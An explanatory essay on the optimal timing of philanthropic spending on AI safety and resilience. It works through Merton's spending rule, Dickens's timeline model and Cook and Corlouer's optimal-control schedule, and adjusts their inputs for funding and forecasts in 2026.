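An AI deadline makes a ten-year wait look much worse. With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the money has a 37% chance of still being useful after ten years, which lowers the ratio from nine to about 3.3. If AI is certain to arrive between 2 and 8 years from now, the ratio falls to zero. The experts may already have allowed for some of this risk, in which case the correction to 3.3 is too large.

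Founders Pledge also warned that its advice applies less well to budgets above $100 million, because donors that large face diminishing returns. Its plan for a long-term fund led to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which started in November 2021 with $1 million and a goal of $100 million, as Inside Philanthropy reported. Trammell, who helped develop the fund, expected it to do the most good when need rose sharply or other funding fell.

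### The standard spending rule

*Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* credits the standard solution to the economist Robert Merton, who published it in 1969. In the classic version of the problem, as Guasoni et al. (2020) describe it, someone divides their wealth between spending and saving indefinitely and has no other income. If investment returns are certain, the share of the fund to spend each year is

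rate = r − (r − δ)/η

Here r is the yearly investment return after inflation. The discount rate δ is the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less. A patient donor's δ includes the risks in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, such as extinction, seizure of the money and changes in the donor's values, but no impatience. The parameter η measures how fast returns diminish as spending within a year rises. If η is 1, doubling a year's spending halves the value of the next dollar, and if η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

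To see where the rule comes from, suppose the donor plans to spend the same amount every year. A dollar moved from this year to next earns r but is discounted by δ, so if r is higher than δ, the donor should move some money to later years. As the donor moves more, each extra dollar of later spending becomes less valuable, and the donor should stop once planned spending grows by (r − δ)/η a year. The fund has to grow at the same rate, so the donor can spend only the part of the return that isn't needed for that growth.

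Suppose r is 7%, δ is 2%, and there is a 10% chance each year that AI makes the money useless. AI could do this by killing everyone, or by making people so rich that they no longer need charity. The chance that the money is still useful after t years is e^(−0.1t), which has the same form as a discount of 10% a year, so δ rises to 12%.

| How fast returns diminish | δ = 2% | δ = 12% |
|---|---|---|
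| η = 0.5 | Keep investing | 17% a year |
| η = 1 | 2% a year | 12% a year |
| η = 2 | 4.5% a year | 9.5% a year |

With η = 1, a $100 million fund would therefore spend $2 million in its first year without the AI risk and $12 million with it. A higher η brings both rates closer to the 7% return, because a donor whose spending has quickly diminishing returns wants to spend similar amounts every year. In the right-hand column δ is higher than r, so the donor is too impatient for Trammell's argument for saving to apply and should let the fund shrink.

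With η = 1, the best spending rate equals the discount rate, δ, whatever the return. Simulations in *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* using American share prices from 1926 to 2021 gave nearly the same result. The best spending rate was 1.00% for a 1% discount rate and 3.02% for a 3% one. With η = 2, the best rates for the same discount rates were 6.00% and 6.89%.

The choice of η therefore matters a great deal. According to *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, experts' median estimate is 1 and their mean is 1.35, but they were estimating how much people benefit from extra income. Returns to research can fall more slowly, as in Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 equally valuable problems, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5. A donor who accepted that value would save everything if there were no AI risk, but would spend 17% a year given the risk.

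### Where the rule fits AI badly

Under a constant 10% hazard, the average remaining wait is always ten years, however long people have already waited, and few forecasters believe that. With η = 1 and any other pattern of risk, the donor should spend at a rate of one divided by the average number of years the money will stay useful, after discounting later years. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2 to 8 years from now, and δ is 2% before counting the risk from AI, that average is 4.7 years and the starting rate is about 21% a year. The rate is high even though AI can't arrive in the first two years. It also changes over time, so the donor needs a schedule instead of a single percentage.

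The rule also assumes that each year's spending does all its good that year, as food aid does. A $100 million fund spending 12% a year would have spent about $70 million by the median arrival date, seven years away, and would still hold about $71 million. Keeping that much makes sense if there will still be hungry people to feed in later years. But alignment research accumulates, and most of its value depends on how much people know when AI arrives.

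If returns are logarithmic in the total amount of research, a sole funder starting from nothing should spend a much larger share at once. With a constant hazard h below the return r, the best initial share is h/r, or 29% for a 2% hazard and a 7% return. If the hazard is at least as high as the return, for example 10% against 7%, the funder should spend everything immediately. This calculation assumes that money turns into research instantly. In practice, the funder could spend only as fast as the field could absorb the money.

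Adding AI risk to δ also leaves out the value of reducing that risk. Wiblin found it odd that a 1% yearly chance of extinction would change the rule's advice so little. Trammell replied that people who expect such a high risk probably also think donors can reduce it, which would make spending now especially valuable in a way δ doesn't capture. A higher hazard rate in the formula only gives the donor a reason to do other good sooner, before extinction. Trammell said that a risk that affects only δ wouldn't make a big difference, and Wiblin gave the example of deadly rays from space that nobody could defend against.

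The rule is also meant for all patient donors together, and the funder with $100 million is only one of them. Trammell advised a single donor to save everything if the others are spending too fast, and to spend as much as possible if they are spending too slowly. Suppose a tenth of the roughly $310 billion that Chuzeville attributed to Anthropic's founders and employees and the OpenAI Foundation eventually goes to AI safety. The $1.6 billion given in 2026 would then be about 5% of the field's wealth, or less if the money behind Coefficient Giving is included. Spending at that rate is too fast if δ is 2% and too slow if δ is 12%. A funder who puts the hazard near 10% should therefore spend its $100 million as quickly as it can find good projects.

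### Dickens's model of AI timelines

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, built a model that includes the AI deadline directly. In it, a single donor represents everyone who funds AI safety. Once a decade, the donor decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. AGI arrives on an unknown date, and making it safe takes an unknown amount of research. If the donor has paid for enough research by then, the outcome is worth the logarithm of the money left over. If not, everyone dies and the outcome is worth nothing.

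Dickens gave both unknowns log-normal distributions, which leave a realistic chance that the true value is many times the median. He then searched for the spending plan with the best expected result over two centuries.

| Median date for AGI | Advice |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | Spend 5% of capital a year for a decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Spend at most 3% a year, near the median date |
| In 100 years | Spend nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

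These rates are surprisingly low for a model in which too little research kills everyone. The main reason is that the donor also wants money left over after AGI. An earlier draft, which gave leftover money no value, recommended spending a much larger share each decade and, under some conditions, everything at once. The log-normal distribution also favours saving, because if the median date passes without AGI, the expected remaining wait gets longer. Waiting does little harm in the model, since it assumes that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale.

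A funder trying to reduce AI risk should probably give little weight to leftover money, and so spend much faster than 5% a year if AGI seems close. Dickens suggested that AGI might change the economy so much that earlier wealth would hardly matter. The model also uses ten-year steps, so it is unsuitable for choosing between 2027 and 2029. Its most robust result, which also held in the earlier draft, is that a donor should spend faster when timelines are shorter.

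In a reply to a reader, Dickens adapted the model to people's working time. He assumed that capacity-building grows the workforce by 20% a year, that the field starts with 1% of the labour it needs, and that the median date for AI's arrival is 2050. With these inputs, the model's output was for everyone to work on capacity-building until 2050. This is an extreme version of Ord's advice to build the movement first, and no research would get done if AI came early.

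### Investment returns if AI comes soon

Both the spending rule and Dickens's model treat the investment return as independent of the arrival date, but the return and the date are probably linked. Shares in AI companies would probably rise fastest in the years before an early arrival. Trammell pointed out that AI might raise returns and might also lower δ by making property safer and helping institutions keep to their original purpose.

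Whether a funder can use these returns depends on lead times. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or much later, and the funder's shares grow by 30% a year in the early case and 5% a year in the late one. After four years, a dollar has become $2.86 or $1.22, an average of $2.04. If the funder then buys something that takes six months to work, and a dollar still achieves as much as it does today, waiting has about doubled the expected good. But a project that takes two years would finish too late in the early case. The money would then do good only in the late case, so its expected value is half of $1.22, or $0.61, which is 39% less than if the funder had spent the dollar at the start.

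A 2026 argument for saving assumes returns of 10 to 100 times. The usual reply is that other donors hold the same shares, so money may be least scarce when returns are highest.

### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates give some evidence about what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon, or who expect to die, have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. In the standard formula, the safe interest rate equals people's discount rate plus η times the expected growth in their consumption. With a discount rate of 1% and η = 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%.

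In July 2021, five-year American government bonds yielded −1.6% after inflation and thirty-year bonds yielded −0.2%, according to *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*. Investors who expected AI to transform the economy within thirty years would have wanted much higher yields. But the formula linking interest rates to growth predicts a positive rate even with ordinary growth, so it didn't fit these yields even without AI. It also implies that consumption and investment returns rise and fall together, but their correlation in data for 16 countries since 1870 was only 0.14. Low interest rates are therefore fairly weak evidence against an early arrival of transformative AI, and yields from 2021 don't show what investors expect now.

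A funder who expects AI sooner than bond investors do could borrow from them at a low rate, spend the money now and repay it from later income. Trammell recommended that donors who think their cause is spending too slowly borrow against future income. Borrowing would be risky for a funder whose later income depends on AI shares, because a crash could leave it unable to repay.

### Value drift and expropriation

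Value drift is a change in what a donor or a fund's managers want the money to achieve. Expropriation is the loss of money through taxes, seizure or theft. Trammell looked informally at foundations and religious orders that were meant to last, and estimated the combined rate of the two risks at about 0.5% a year. Individuals' values change faster. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* uses 10% a year as an illustrative rate of value drift.

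Over five years, a 0.5% yearly risk of value drift removes 2.5% of the expected value, and a 10% yearly risk removes 39%. With η = 1, a 10% yearly risk of value drift raises the spending rate by the same amount as a 10% yearly chance that AI arrives. A funder planning around the Anthropic founders' non-binding pledges should assume a yearly risk of value drift well above 0.5%.

Trammell suggested that donors who want to wait should use a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charity. Donors can't take the money back, but they can still lose interest in AI and give it to an unrelated charity. A trust with a narrower legal purpose would prevent that, but its purpose could become obsolete. He mentioned ScotsCare, founded centuries ago to help poor Scots in London, as a charity that outlasted the problem it was set up to solve. A trust restricted to one alignment method could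 become obsolete within a few years.

### Objections to waiting

Bouchard argued in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) that if investing is a good idea, poor people can do it themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion now and they invested it at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion after a century. Trammell answers that they would spend most of the money, because people give less weight to their descendants than to themselves, while a patient donor weighs both equally. This reply depends on a disputed moral view, but the dispute hardly matters for AI, because an alignment laboratory can't invest a grant for a century and still use it in time.

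Another objection to saving is that some research has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order, which Ord gave as a reason to start early. Trammell thought this mattered little, because a donor who doesn't fund a ten-year project this year can fund another next year, with more money. That is reasonable for a fund with no deadline, but if AI arrives in ten years, a ten-year project started next year will finish too late.

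Trammell also found it suspicious that donors in so many causes, including poverty, animal welfare and extinction risk, had concluded that now was the best time to give. But he accepted that people who expect transformative AI within about a decade have an important opportunity to spend that will soon be gone. He thought the choice was unclear for people with longer timelines. He saw about a one-in-three chance that he would later wish he had recommended less saving.

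His remaining argument was that a donor can spend saved money later but can't recover money already spent. This favours saving when the donor expects to learn more and the opportunities will still be there. He acknowledged that a missed chance to prevent an extinction is also irreversible.

### The discount rate for resilience

A donor who funds resilience can use the same rule with a lower δ. Respirators and emergency food also help in natural pandemics and nuclear wars, so the money may still be useful after transformative AI arrives, particularly if the takeoff is slow. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, but only half of the possible arrivals would make further resilience spending pointless. AI then adds 5 percentage points to δ instead of 10, so δ is 7% instead of 12%. If investments also return 7%, the rule gives a spending rate of 7% for any η.

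On these assumptions, a $100 million resilience fund should spend $7 million in its first year, while an alignment fund with η = 1 should spend $12 million. The figure of one half is a guess. A donor who cares only about attacks by AI systems, or by people using them, during a fast takeoff should use nearly the same δ as an alignment donor. A donor who mainly wants to protect people from ordinary epidemics should use a δ closer to 2%.

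The rule suits resilience better than research in one respect, because a stockpile protects people every year it exists. A donor who waits five years to buy one gives up five years of protection, and investment returns can't make up for deaths in an outbreak during that time. But the rule spreads spending smoothly, while resilience often has large upfront costs. If a respirator production line costs $30 million, a funder spending $7 million a year would need more than four years to buy it. The funder should compare the whole cost with the protection gained by having the line sooner.

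Trammell doubted that COVID-19 was a reason for patient donors to spend more, since most of the harm would come within a few years and governments were willing to pay. He preferred to wait until donors could afford more substantial preparation, or until a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects. This argument is stronger against funding emergency relief than against buying equipment beforehand. Governments spend heavily once people are dying, but after the American cuts to medical countermeasures in 2025, a donor can't assume that someone else will pay for preparation.

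## A spending schedule computed by optimal control

The donor in Dickens's model makes one spending decision a decade and wants money left over after AGI as well as a good outcome from it. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (October 2022), Cook and Corlouer let spending change continuously and count only the chance that AGI goes well. They concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%.

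### Money, research and influence

A single funder in the model controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides it between research, influence and saving. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe AI models that the funder's side could use. Influence is the control that the funder's side has over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With the main inputs filled in, money M, research R and influence I change each year as follows:

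M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M′, R′ and I′ are the yearly rates of change. The funder chooses x, the yearly spending on research, and y, the yearly spending on influence, both in millions of dollars. Unspent money grows at the rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The 20% reflects new donors as well as investment returns.

The exponents on spending, 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, mean that returns diminish within a year. Doubling research spending produces 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling influence spending produces 1.15 times as much new influence. An exponent of 0.3 corresponds to an η of 0.7 in Merton's rule.

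The factor I^0.3 makes influence cheaper for a funder who already has some, because people tend to trust those they know. Cook and Corlouer allowed for a similar factor in research. They were unsure whether existing research makes later research cheaper or more expensive, so they set the exponent to zero, which removes the factor from the equation.

The factor c is how much influence a given sum buys, compared with 2015. The paper puts c at 0.6 in 2022 and projects that it will eventually fall to 0.02, as more groups try to influence AI developers and the number of developers grows.

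The last terms are losses, with research becoming outdated at about 3% a year and influence fading at about 25% a year. Influence can fade, for example, when a company where the funder has contacts falls behind its rivals. If AGI arrives eight years after a purchase, about 79% of the research is still useful, but only 14% of the influence remains.

| Input | Main value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
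| Exponent on research spending | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Exponent on influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Yearly loss rate of research | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Yearly loss rate of influence | 0.25 | 0.15 to 3 |
| Discount rate | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of money in 2022 | 20% | 5% to 40% |
| Long-run growth of money | 8.5% | 3% to 15% |

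Cook made the estimates himself and wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Users can set about 40 inputs, and the two men urged funders to enter their own estimates.

### From preparedness to a chance of success

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 set how much research and influence matter, respectively. The 0.3 sets how easily one can replace the other, and at 1 they would be perfect substitutes. At 0.3, a funder with 100 units of each has a preparedness of 100, while a funder with 200 units of research and no influence has only 36, so a safety method that no developer will use does little good in this model.

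If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

This is an S-shaped curve. S0 is the preparedness at which the chance of success is 50%, and l sets how steeply that chance rises around S0. Cook and Corlouer used three versions of the curve, one for each level of difficulty. The right-hand column below follows from their inputs.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Steepness l | Extra preparedness needed for even odds |
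|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5 units |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units |

For comparison, $200 million a year adds about five units of research a year before losses.

The funder wants the spending plan with the highest value of

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

The integral runs over every future date t. It weights the chance Q(t) of success if AGI arrives then by the probability density p(t) of arrival at that date. The discount rate d accounts for other disasters that would make the work useless. At 2% a year, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022.

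### Why the exponents favour smooth spending

A funder that splits its research budget evenly over two years produces 2 × 0.5^0.3 = 1.62 times as much research as one that spends it all in one year. For influence, which has an exponent of 0.2, the same split produces 1.74 times as much. Splitting the research budget evenly over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it in one, ignoring investment growth and losses.

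Investment growth matters much less than this. Money that grows by 20% and then goes into a single year of research buys only 5.6% more (1.2^0.3 = 1.056). A funder needs about ten times the money to double what it gets from one year.

A deadline is a reason to spend more of the money early, but not all of it. Suppose the funder has two years to spend in, unspent money grows by 20% between them, and research from the second year has probability q of being in time. If q is 1, the funder should spend 48% of its money in the first year. If q is 0.8, it should spend 56%, and if q is 0.5, it should spend 71% and keep the other 29% for the second year.

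These figures depend on the exponent, and there is little evidence for its value. Cook and Corlouer suggested estimating it from citations or researchers' output, but they used a guess. With an exponent of 0.6, the top of their range, splitting a budget over two years produces only 1.32 times as much research as spending it all in one year.

### How optimal control finds the schedule

A funder planning for two years can find the best split by trying a few, but over 78 years there are far too many possible schedules to try. Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that finds the best path for something that changes over time, such as a rocket's fuel use or a fund's spending.

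The method values each stock (money, research or influence) at each date by how much one more unit of it would add to U. Mathematicians call these values costates, and economists call them shadow prices. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple case in which a company divides its computing power among safety research, building more capable models and serving customers during an 18-month takeoff. One more unit of safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so its shadow price at any moment is the amount of danger still ahead.

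Under the funder's best schedule, the last dollar it spends on research adds as much to U as the last dollar it spends on influence or a dollar it keeps. If one of these uses added more, the funder could increase U by moving money to it.

The values must also change consistently over time. The value of a dollar falls at the rate r, because a dollar held later has less time to grow. A unit of research is worth the total difference it can still make, after losses, at all the possible AGI arrival dates ahead. Its value usually falls as those dates pass without AGI.

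Putting these conditions together gives a simple rule for research spending, with the main exponent of 0.3:

growth in yearly spending = (r − f) / 0.7

Here f is the yearly rate at which the value of a unit of research falls. If money grows by 20% a year and research loses 6% of its value a year, spending should rise by 20% a year. If money grows by 8.5% and research loses 12%, spending should fall by 5% a year. Under the best schedule, spending therefore tends to rise while money is growing quickly and to fall once most of the likely arrival dates have passed.

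The rule gives the shape of the schedule but not its starting level. To find that level, the program adjusts the whole path until it meets the conditions at both ends. The funder starts with known amounts of money, research and influence, and should end the period with no money left. Research and influence also have no further value at the end, because the calculation doesn't count later arrivals. Cook and Corlouer warned that the program doesn't always find the best schedule. It can settle on one that is better than all similar schedules but worse than a very different one.

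### Results by arrival date and difficulty

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the gains in U over spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
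| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5% (1.55%) |

The spending figures are approximate. Cook and Corlouer gave values between 5% and 9% for the two lowest at different points in their essay. They also wrote that the best schedule was around 30% better in the medium case with a 2040 median, twice the figure in their table. The gains are relative, so a 14.9% improvement would raise a 20% chance of success to about 23%.

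Many of these spending rates don't shrink the fund. Spending 12% a year from a fund that earns 20% still leaves it larger. The gains were smaller, about 5% to 15%, when compared with a funder who spends all the fund's earnings and so keeps it level.

An earlier median raises the spending rate at every level of difficulty, but the effect of difficulty is not consistent. Of all the difficulty levels, the hard case has the highest rate when the median is 2030 and the lowest when it is 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. In the hard case, an extra unit of preparedness adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success at the start and 1.25 points when that chance is near 50%. A funder with decades can save until it can reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years has to get as far up the curve as it can with the money it has.

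More money raises the best rate for a similar reason. With ten times the capital, the funder could move directly toward the steep part of the curve. In the standard case, U is 0.317 with $4 billion, 0.219 with half as much and 0.668 with ten times as much. Adding $400 million to the $4 billion raises U to 0.332, a little under 0.4 percentage points per $100 million.

Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which a funder who expects AGI around 2030 should save money in case it arrives late. One such case combined a current chance of success of 0.1% with a low discount rate and research that could largely replace influence. They also found that a funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 should spend heavily at once in one case, where research couldn't replace influence and influence was fading fast or becoming expensive. They thought this second case deserved more study because a funder can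 act on it only early.

One of their results is relevant to Ord's point about research that has to happen in order. They expected early spending to be higher if existing research makes further research cheaper. It was also higher if existing research makes further research more expensive, as it might when everything depends on a few hard problems. They had no explanation for this second result and planned to look into it.

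In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws nearly all of the inputs at random many times, to find a schedule that does well on average. The best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. The best schedule with a single change of rate in 2030 was about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

The simulation gives lower rates than most of the nine cases, partly because a fixed rate has to work for the whole century. A funder who spent 25% every year would have very little left if AGI came late. The simulated investments can also lose money. The 8% rate is the better guide for someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is or when AGI will come, and it is still more than twice the rate at which funders were spending in 2022.

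### The warning period

In the nine main cases, AGI arrives without notice. In a variation, the funder learns from a "fire alarm" exactly how long is left. With six months of warning, in which the funder can spend 10% of its money, U is 36% higher than with no warning. With a year of warning, in which it can spend 20%, U is 56% higher. Those gains would raise the standard value of U, 0.317, to about 0.43 and 0.49 respectively.

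Cook and Corlouer limited the share to 10% or 20% because funders might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell their investments or make grants quickly enough. They based the length of the warning on how far a less careful company would be behind a leader that had built AGI and was holding it back.

When the funder could expect a warning, the best schedule was to spend more before the alarm, even though it might seem better to save more. Cook and Corlouer suspected that a warning works like extra starting money because it leaves the funder better prepared whenever AGI comes. That moves the funder closer to the steep part of the success curve, which makes earlier work more valuable too.

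Their inputs for the warning period add two further reasons. First, existing research and influence make last-minute work more productive, so doubling the research done beforehand increases what the same late spending produces by 23%. Second, they assumed very low returns to late money, with an exponent of 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, since only a few people inside a company might be able to do useful work by then. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the money produces only 12% more research, so the funder has almost no reason to build a larger reserve.

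Trammell found an error in this part of the model. The value of spending after the alarm, compared with before it, depends on whether the funder counts in millions or billions of dollars, which should make no difference. For example, leaving aside the effect of existing research, spending $800 million a year produces 800^0.3 = 7.4 units of research a year before the alarm and 800^0.05 = 1.4 afterwards if counted in millions. If counted in billions, the figures are 0.94 and 0.99, so late spending looks slightly better than early spending.

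The low exponent is also unrealistic if spending is measured in millions of dollars. It implies that spending $1 million a year after the alarm would produce more than 70% as much research as spending $800 million a year.

Cook accepted the criticism but noted that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the error doesn't affect them. He proposed using the same exponent before and after the alarm, and multiplying the late result by a constant that users could set. He later wrote that he had not computed results with a corrected approach.

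The correction could well reverse the finding about early spending. In the Monte Carlo simulation, Cook assumed that money spent late has the same returns as money spent early, and he expected that removing the alarm would raise the best early spending rate. He also told Trammell that the main results probably overstate how fast to spend if there will be many good opportunities after an alarm. Expecting an alarm is therefore a reason to save if money spent late can buy useful work, and the 36% and 56% gains are of little help in deciding how large a reserve to keep.

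### Assets that grow and work that decays

Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model that separates two kinds of thing a field can have. Capacity, K, includes people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, and it grows if the field leaves it alone. Direct work, C, helps immediately but soon loses its value. Applying safety ideas to the AI systems now in use is an example, and so is asking policymakers for a favour. With their inputs,

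K′ = rK − x

C′ = c × x^0.3 − 0.5C

Here x is the rate at which the field uses up capacity to do direct work. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The same amount of direct work takes more capacity over time, just as influence becomes more expensive in the main model, although c never falls below 0.5. At the loss rate of 0.5, 61% of the work is still useful after one year and 37% after two. The chance of success depends only on C, following an S-shaped curve, so capacity helps only when the field turns it into direct work.

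The best schedule uses most capacity around the time when AGI is likely. With a median AGI date of 2030, Cook and Corlouer found that the field should use 5% to 10% of its capacity each year on direct work. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it should use no more than about 3%. These rates look much lower than the main model's because the main model counts hiring and training researchers as spending, while the alternate model counts them as growth. The alternate model is therefore compatible with giving away a lot of money early, if the money builds capacity.

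They applied this distinction only to AI safety, and extending it to resilience is an inference. Emergency patching is a clear example of direct work, since new software and new attacks soon make old patches inadequate. Outbreak drills, which staff forget, and extra shifts at monitoring laboratories, which protect people only while someone is working them, also count as direct work. A funder should time this spending to coincide with the danger. Trained infection-control staff who can teach others, and hospitals' trust in a supplier, are closer to capacity.

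Respirators fit the model less well. Like direct work, they expire, but a stock that lasts five years loses value much more slowly than the model assumes. Manufacturers also need time to make them, whereas in the model x produces C immediately. The exponent of 0.3 is wrong for a stockpile, because its returns hardly diminish until it is big enough. Findings about which crops grow in dim light fit neither category, since they neither multiply nor fade quickly.

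### Spending that peaks after the most likely date

In every version of the alternate model, the use of capacity peaks after the most likely date for AGI. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer had already argued that waiting makes sense while the field's capacity is growing faster than the probability of AGI arriving is falling. For example, if the yearly probability falls by 10% after its peak, and the discount rate takes off another 2%, a field that grows by 20% a year still gains by holding some capacity back.

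The result is less strange given the shape of their forecasts, which they fitted with log-normal curves that rise quickly to a peak and then fall slowly. For a median of 2040, with a 75% chance of arrival by 2060, the peak falls in about 2027. For the 2030 and 2050 medians used in the alternate model, it falls in about 2024 and 2033. In each case, the chance that AGI arrives after the peak is between 83% and 89%. A field that used up its capacity at the peak would have little left for the years when AGI would probably arrive.

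So the result shows how much the model's output depends on the choice of curve, but it isn't a good reason to reject the model. A log-normal curve also gives almost no chance of arrival in the first year or two. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that a forecast with more weight on the next few years would raise early spending. Many funders in 2026 would want that change.

### The inputs in 2026

The $4 billion of starting capital came from an estimate that donors in effective altruism had $32.3 billion, of which about 15% would go to AI risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, held $17 billion of the $32.3 billion. Van der Merwe and Stafforini wrote in *#6*, an issue of their newsletter *Future Matters*, that he had been one of the largest supporters of work on the long-term future until FTX collapsed. Removing his share reduces the $4 billion proportionally to about $1.9 billion, which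 lowers the best spending rate.

The fortunes from AI companies more than offset that correction. Chuzeville cites Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, with potential spending of $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If a tenth of the assets went to AI safety, the field would have about nine times the capital assumed in the model. This is close to the model run with ten times the capital, where the best spending rate was much higher.

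But most of this money arrives when its owners can sell their shares, whereas the model assumes a fund that grows smoothly. In preliminary runs, Cook and Corlouer added new donors over time and doubted that this would change their advice much. However, yearly funding rises almost 17-fold between 2027 and 2028 in Chuzeville's base case. With an exponent of 0.3, the marginal dollar would buy about seven times as much research in 2027 as in 2028. A funder with $100 million in cash would need a sevenfold return in one year to justify waiting. If funding rose only fourfold, the funder would still need a 2.6-fold return. Carol N also expects money from new donors to grow faster than investment returns, and favours spending 30–50% before the end of 2029 instead of 5%.

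That calculation applies to a small funder who takes other people's spending as given, but the model has only one funder. Cook said it began as a model of funding to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, where there is more or less one large donor. He thought the simplification worked well enough for AI risk in general. Trammell thought this kind of model was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of the budget has to consider how others will respond, which makes it a game theory problem and much harder to solve. Trammell also thought the model's errors were large enough to make its numbers unreliable, though he had only skimmed parts of it.

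Forecasts of AGI's arrival have also changed since Cook and Corlouer wrote, when the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance before 2028 is more extreme than any of their nine cases and would raise the best spending rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 would keep the best rate in the right-hand column, at 5% to 15%. If a tenth of the $370 billion goes to AI safety, the rough estimate of $1.6 billion in giving for 2026 is about 4% of the field's wealth, and Chuzeville's narrower count of $0.41 billion for 2027 is about 1%, both below even that range.

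A higher discount rate would also bring spending forward. The rate in the model is 2%, but *We need unhobbled donors* calls the discount rate on spending "extremely high" because political opportunities are closing. That argument applies most to spending on influence, which already becomes more expensive over time in the model. Raising the discount rate d for both research and influence would therefore count the closing opportunities twice in the influence part of the budget.

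Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was leaving out research by people the funder doesn't pay. This matters more now that most AI safety papers come from outside the organisations that safety funders support. They suggested raising the discount rate to allow for the chance that others solve the problem first, which would favour early spending. But outside research also raises preparedness. If alignment is hard, that could bring the funder to the steep part of the curve later on and make money more valuable then, so it is unclear whether accounting for outside research favours earlier or later spending.

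AI companies' own safety research may also depend on what funders do. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that these companies may do less safety work when outsiders do work that is commercially useful to them. A model that treats the companies' research as a fixed amount would miss this. The effect is much weaker for work that reduces extreme risks without helping a company's products, so it matters more for what a funder should pay for than for when to spend.

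The model also keeps returns to spending constant over time. Cook and Corlouer pointed out that funders in 2022 had too few people to assess grants and too few projects that could grow, and that early grants could ease both problems. If the field will be able to absorb much more money in a few years, the funder should postpone some research spending but bring forward grants that build capacity. An essay from The Counterfactual argues that even in 2026, expanding existing fellowships and research groups would not be enough to use the new fortunes well.

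Some readers of the 2022 essay raised a stronger objection to the model, which assumes an endless supply of projects, each a little less useful than the last, so that extra spending always does some good. One reader suspected that funders had already paid for everything that looked worthwhile, and that spending much faster would do harm, for example by giving the field a reputation for waste. If so, the highest rates in the table are too high, however soon AGI arrives.

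Placing value on money left over after AGI would lower the spending rate, as it did for Dickens in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. But Cook has since written that capital will most likely be useless after AGI, and that more aggressive giving therefore makes sense.

After Trammell's comments, Cook hoped to publish a new version that assumed less money and earlier arrival dates. Apart from the Monte Carlo simulation, no rerun seems to have appeared. A new version would also need to include labour, which the model leaves out. If AI systems make safety research much cheaper shortly before the danger, the funder should save more. Forethought's MacAskill and Davidson argue for spending most of the money then.

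Gan's model gives a rough idea of how large the change would have to be, though it concerns a company's computing power, not a charity's money. In the baseline, the company should do more of its safety research early, relative to the computing power it gives customers. This reverses only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the takeoff, and even that might not be enough. Several of Gan's assumptions favour early work, including that the danger ends with the takeoff.

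*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, compares an early pause for safety research with a later one. The later pause is better only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and early findings would lose their value before they were needed. At Cook and Corlouer's loss rate of 3% a year, very little research would be lost over a few years. A funder who expects today's findings to be obsolete by 2029 would have to assume a far higher loss rate, and would have a stronger reason to save.

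## Saving money to buy AI research labour

A funder could save its money until AI systems can do safety research themselves, then pay for their labour instead of people's. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson made this case to large donors in Forethought's July 2026 podcast. They were talking informally about research in progress, and also raised several of the main objections.

### The case for waiting

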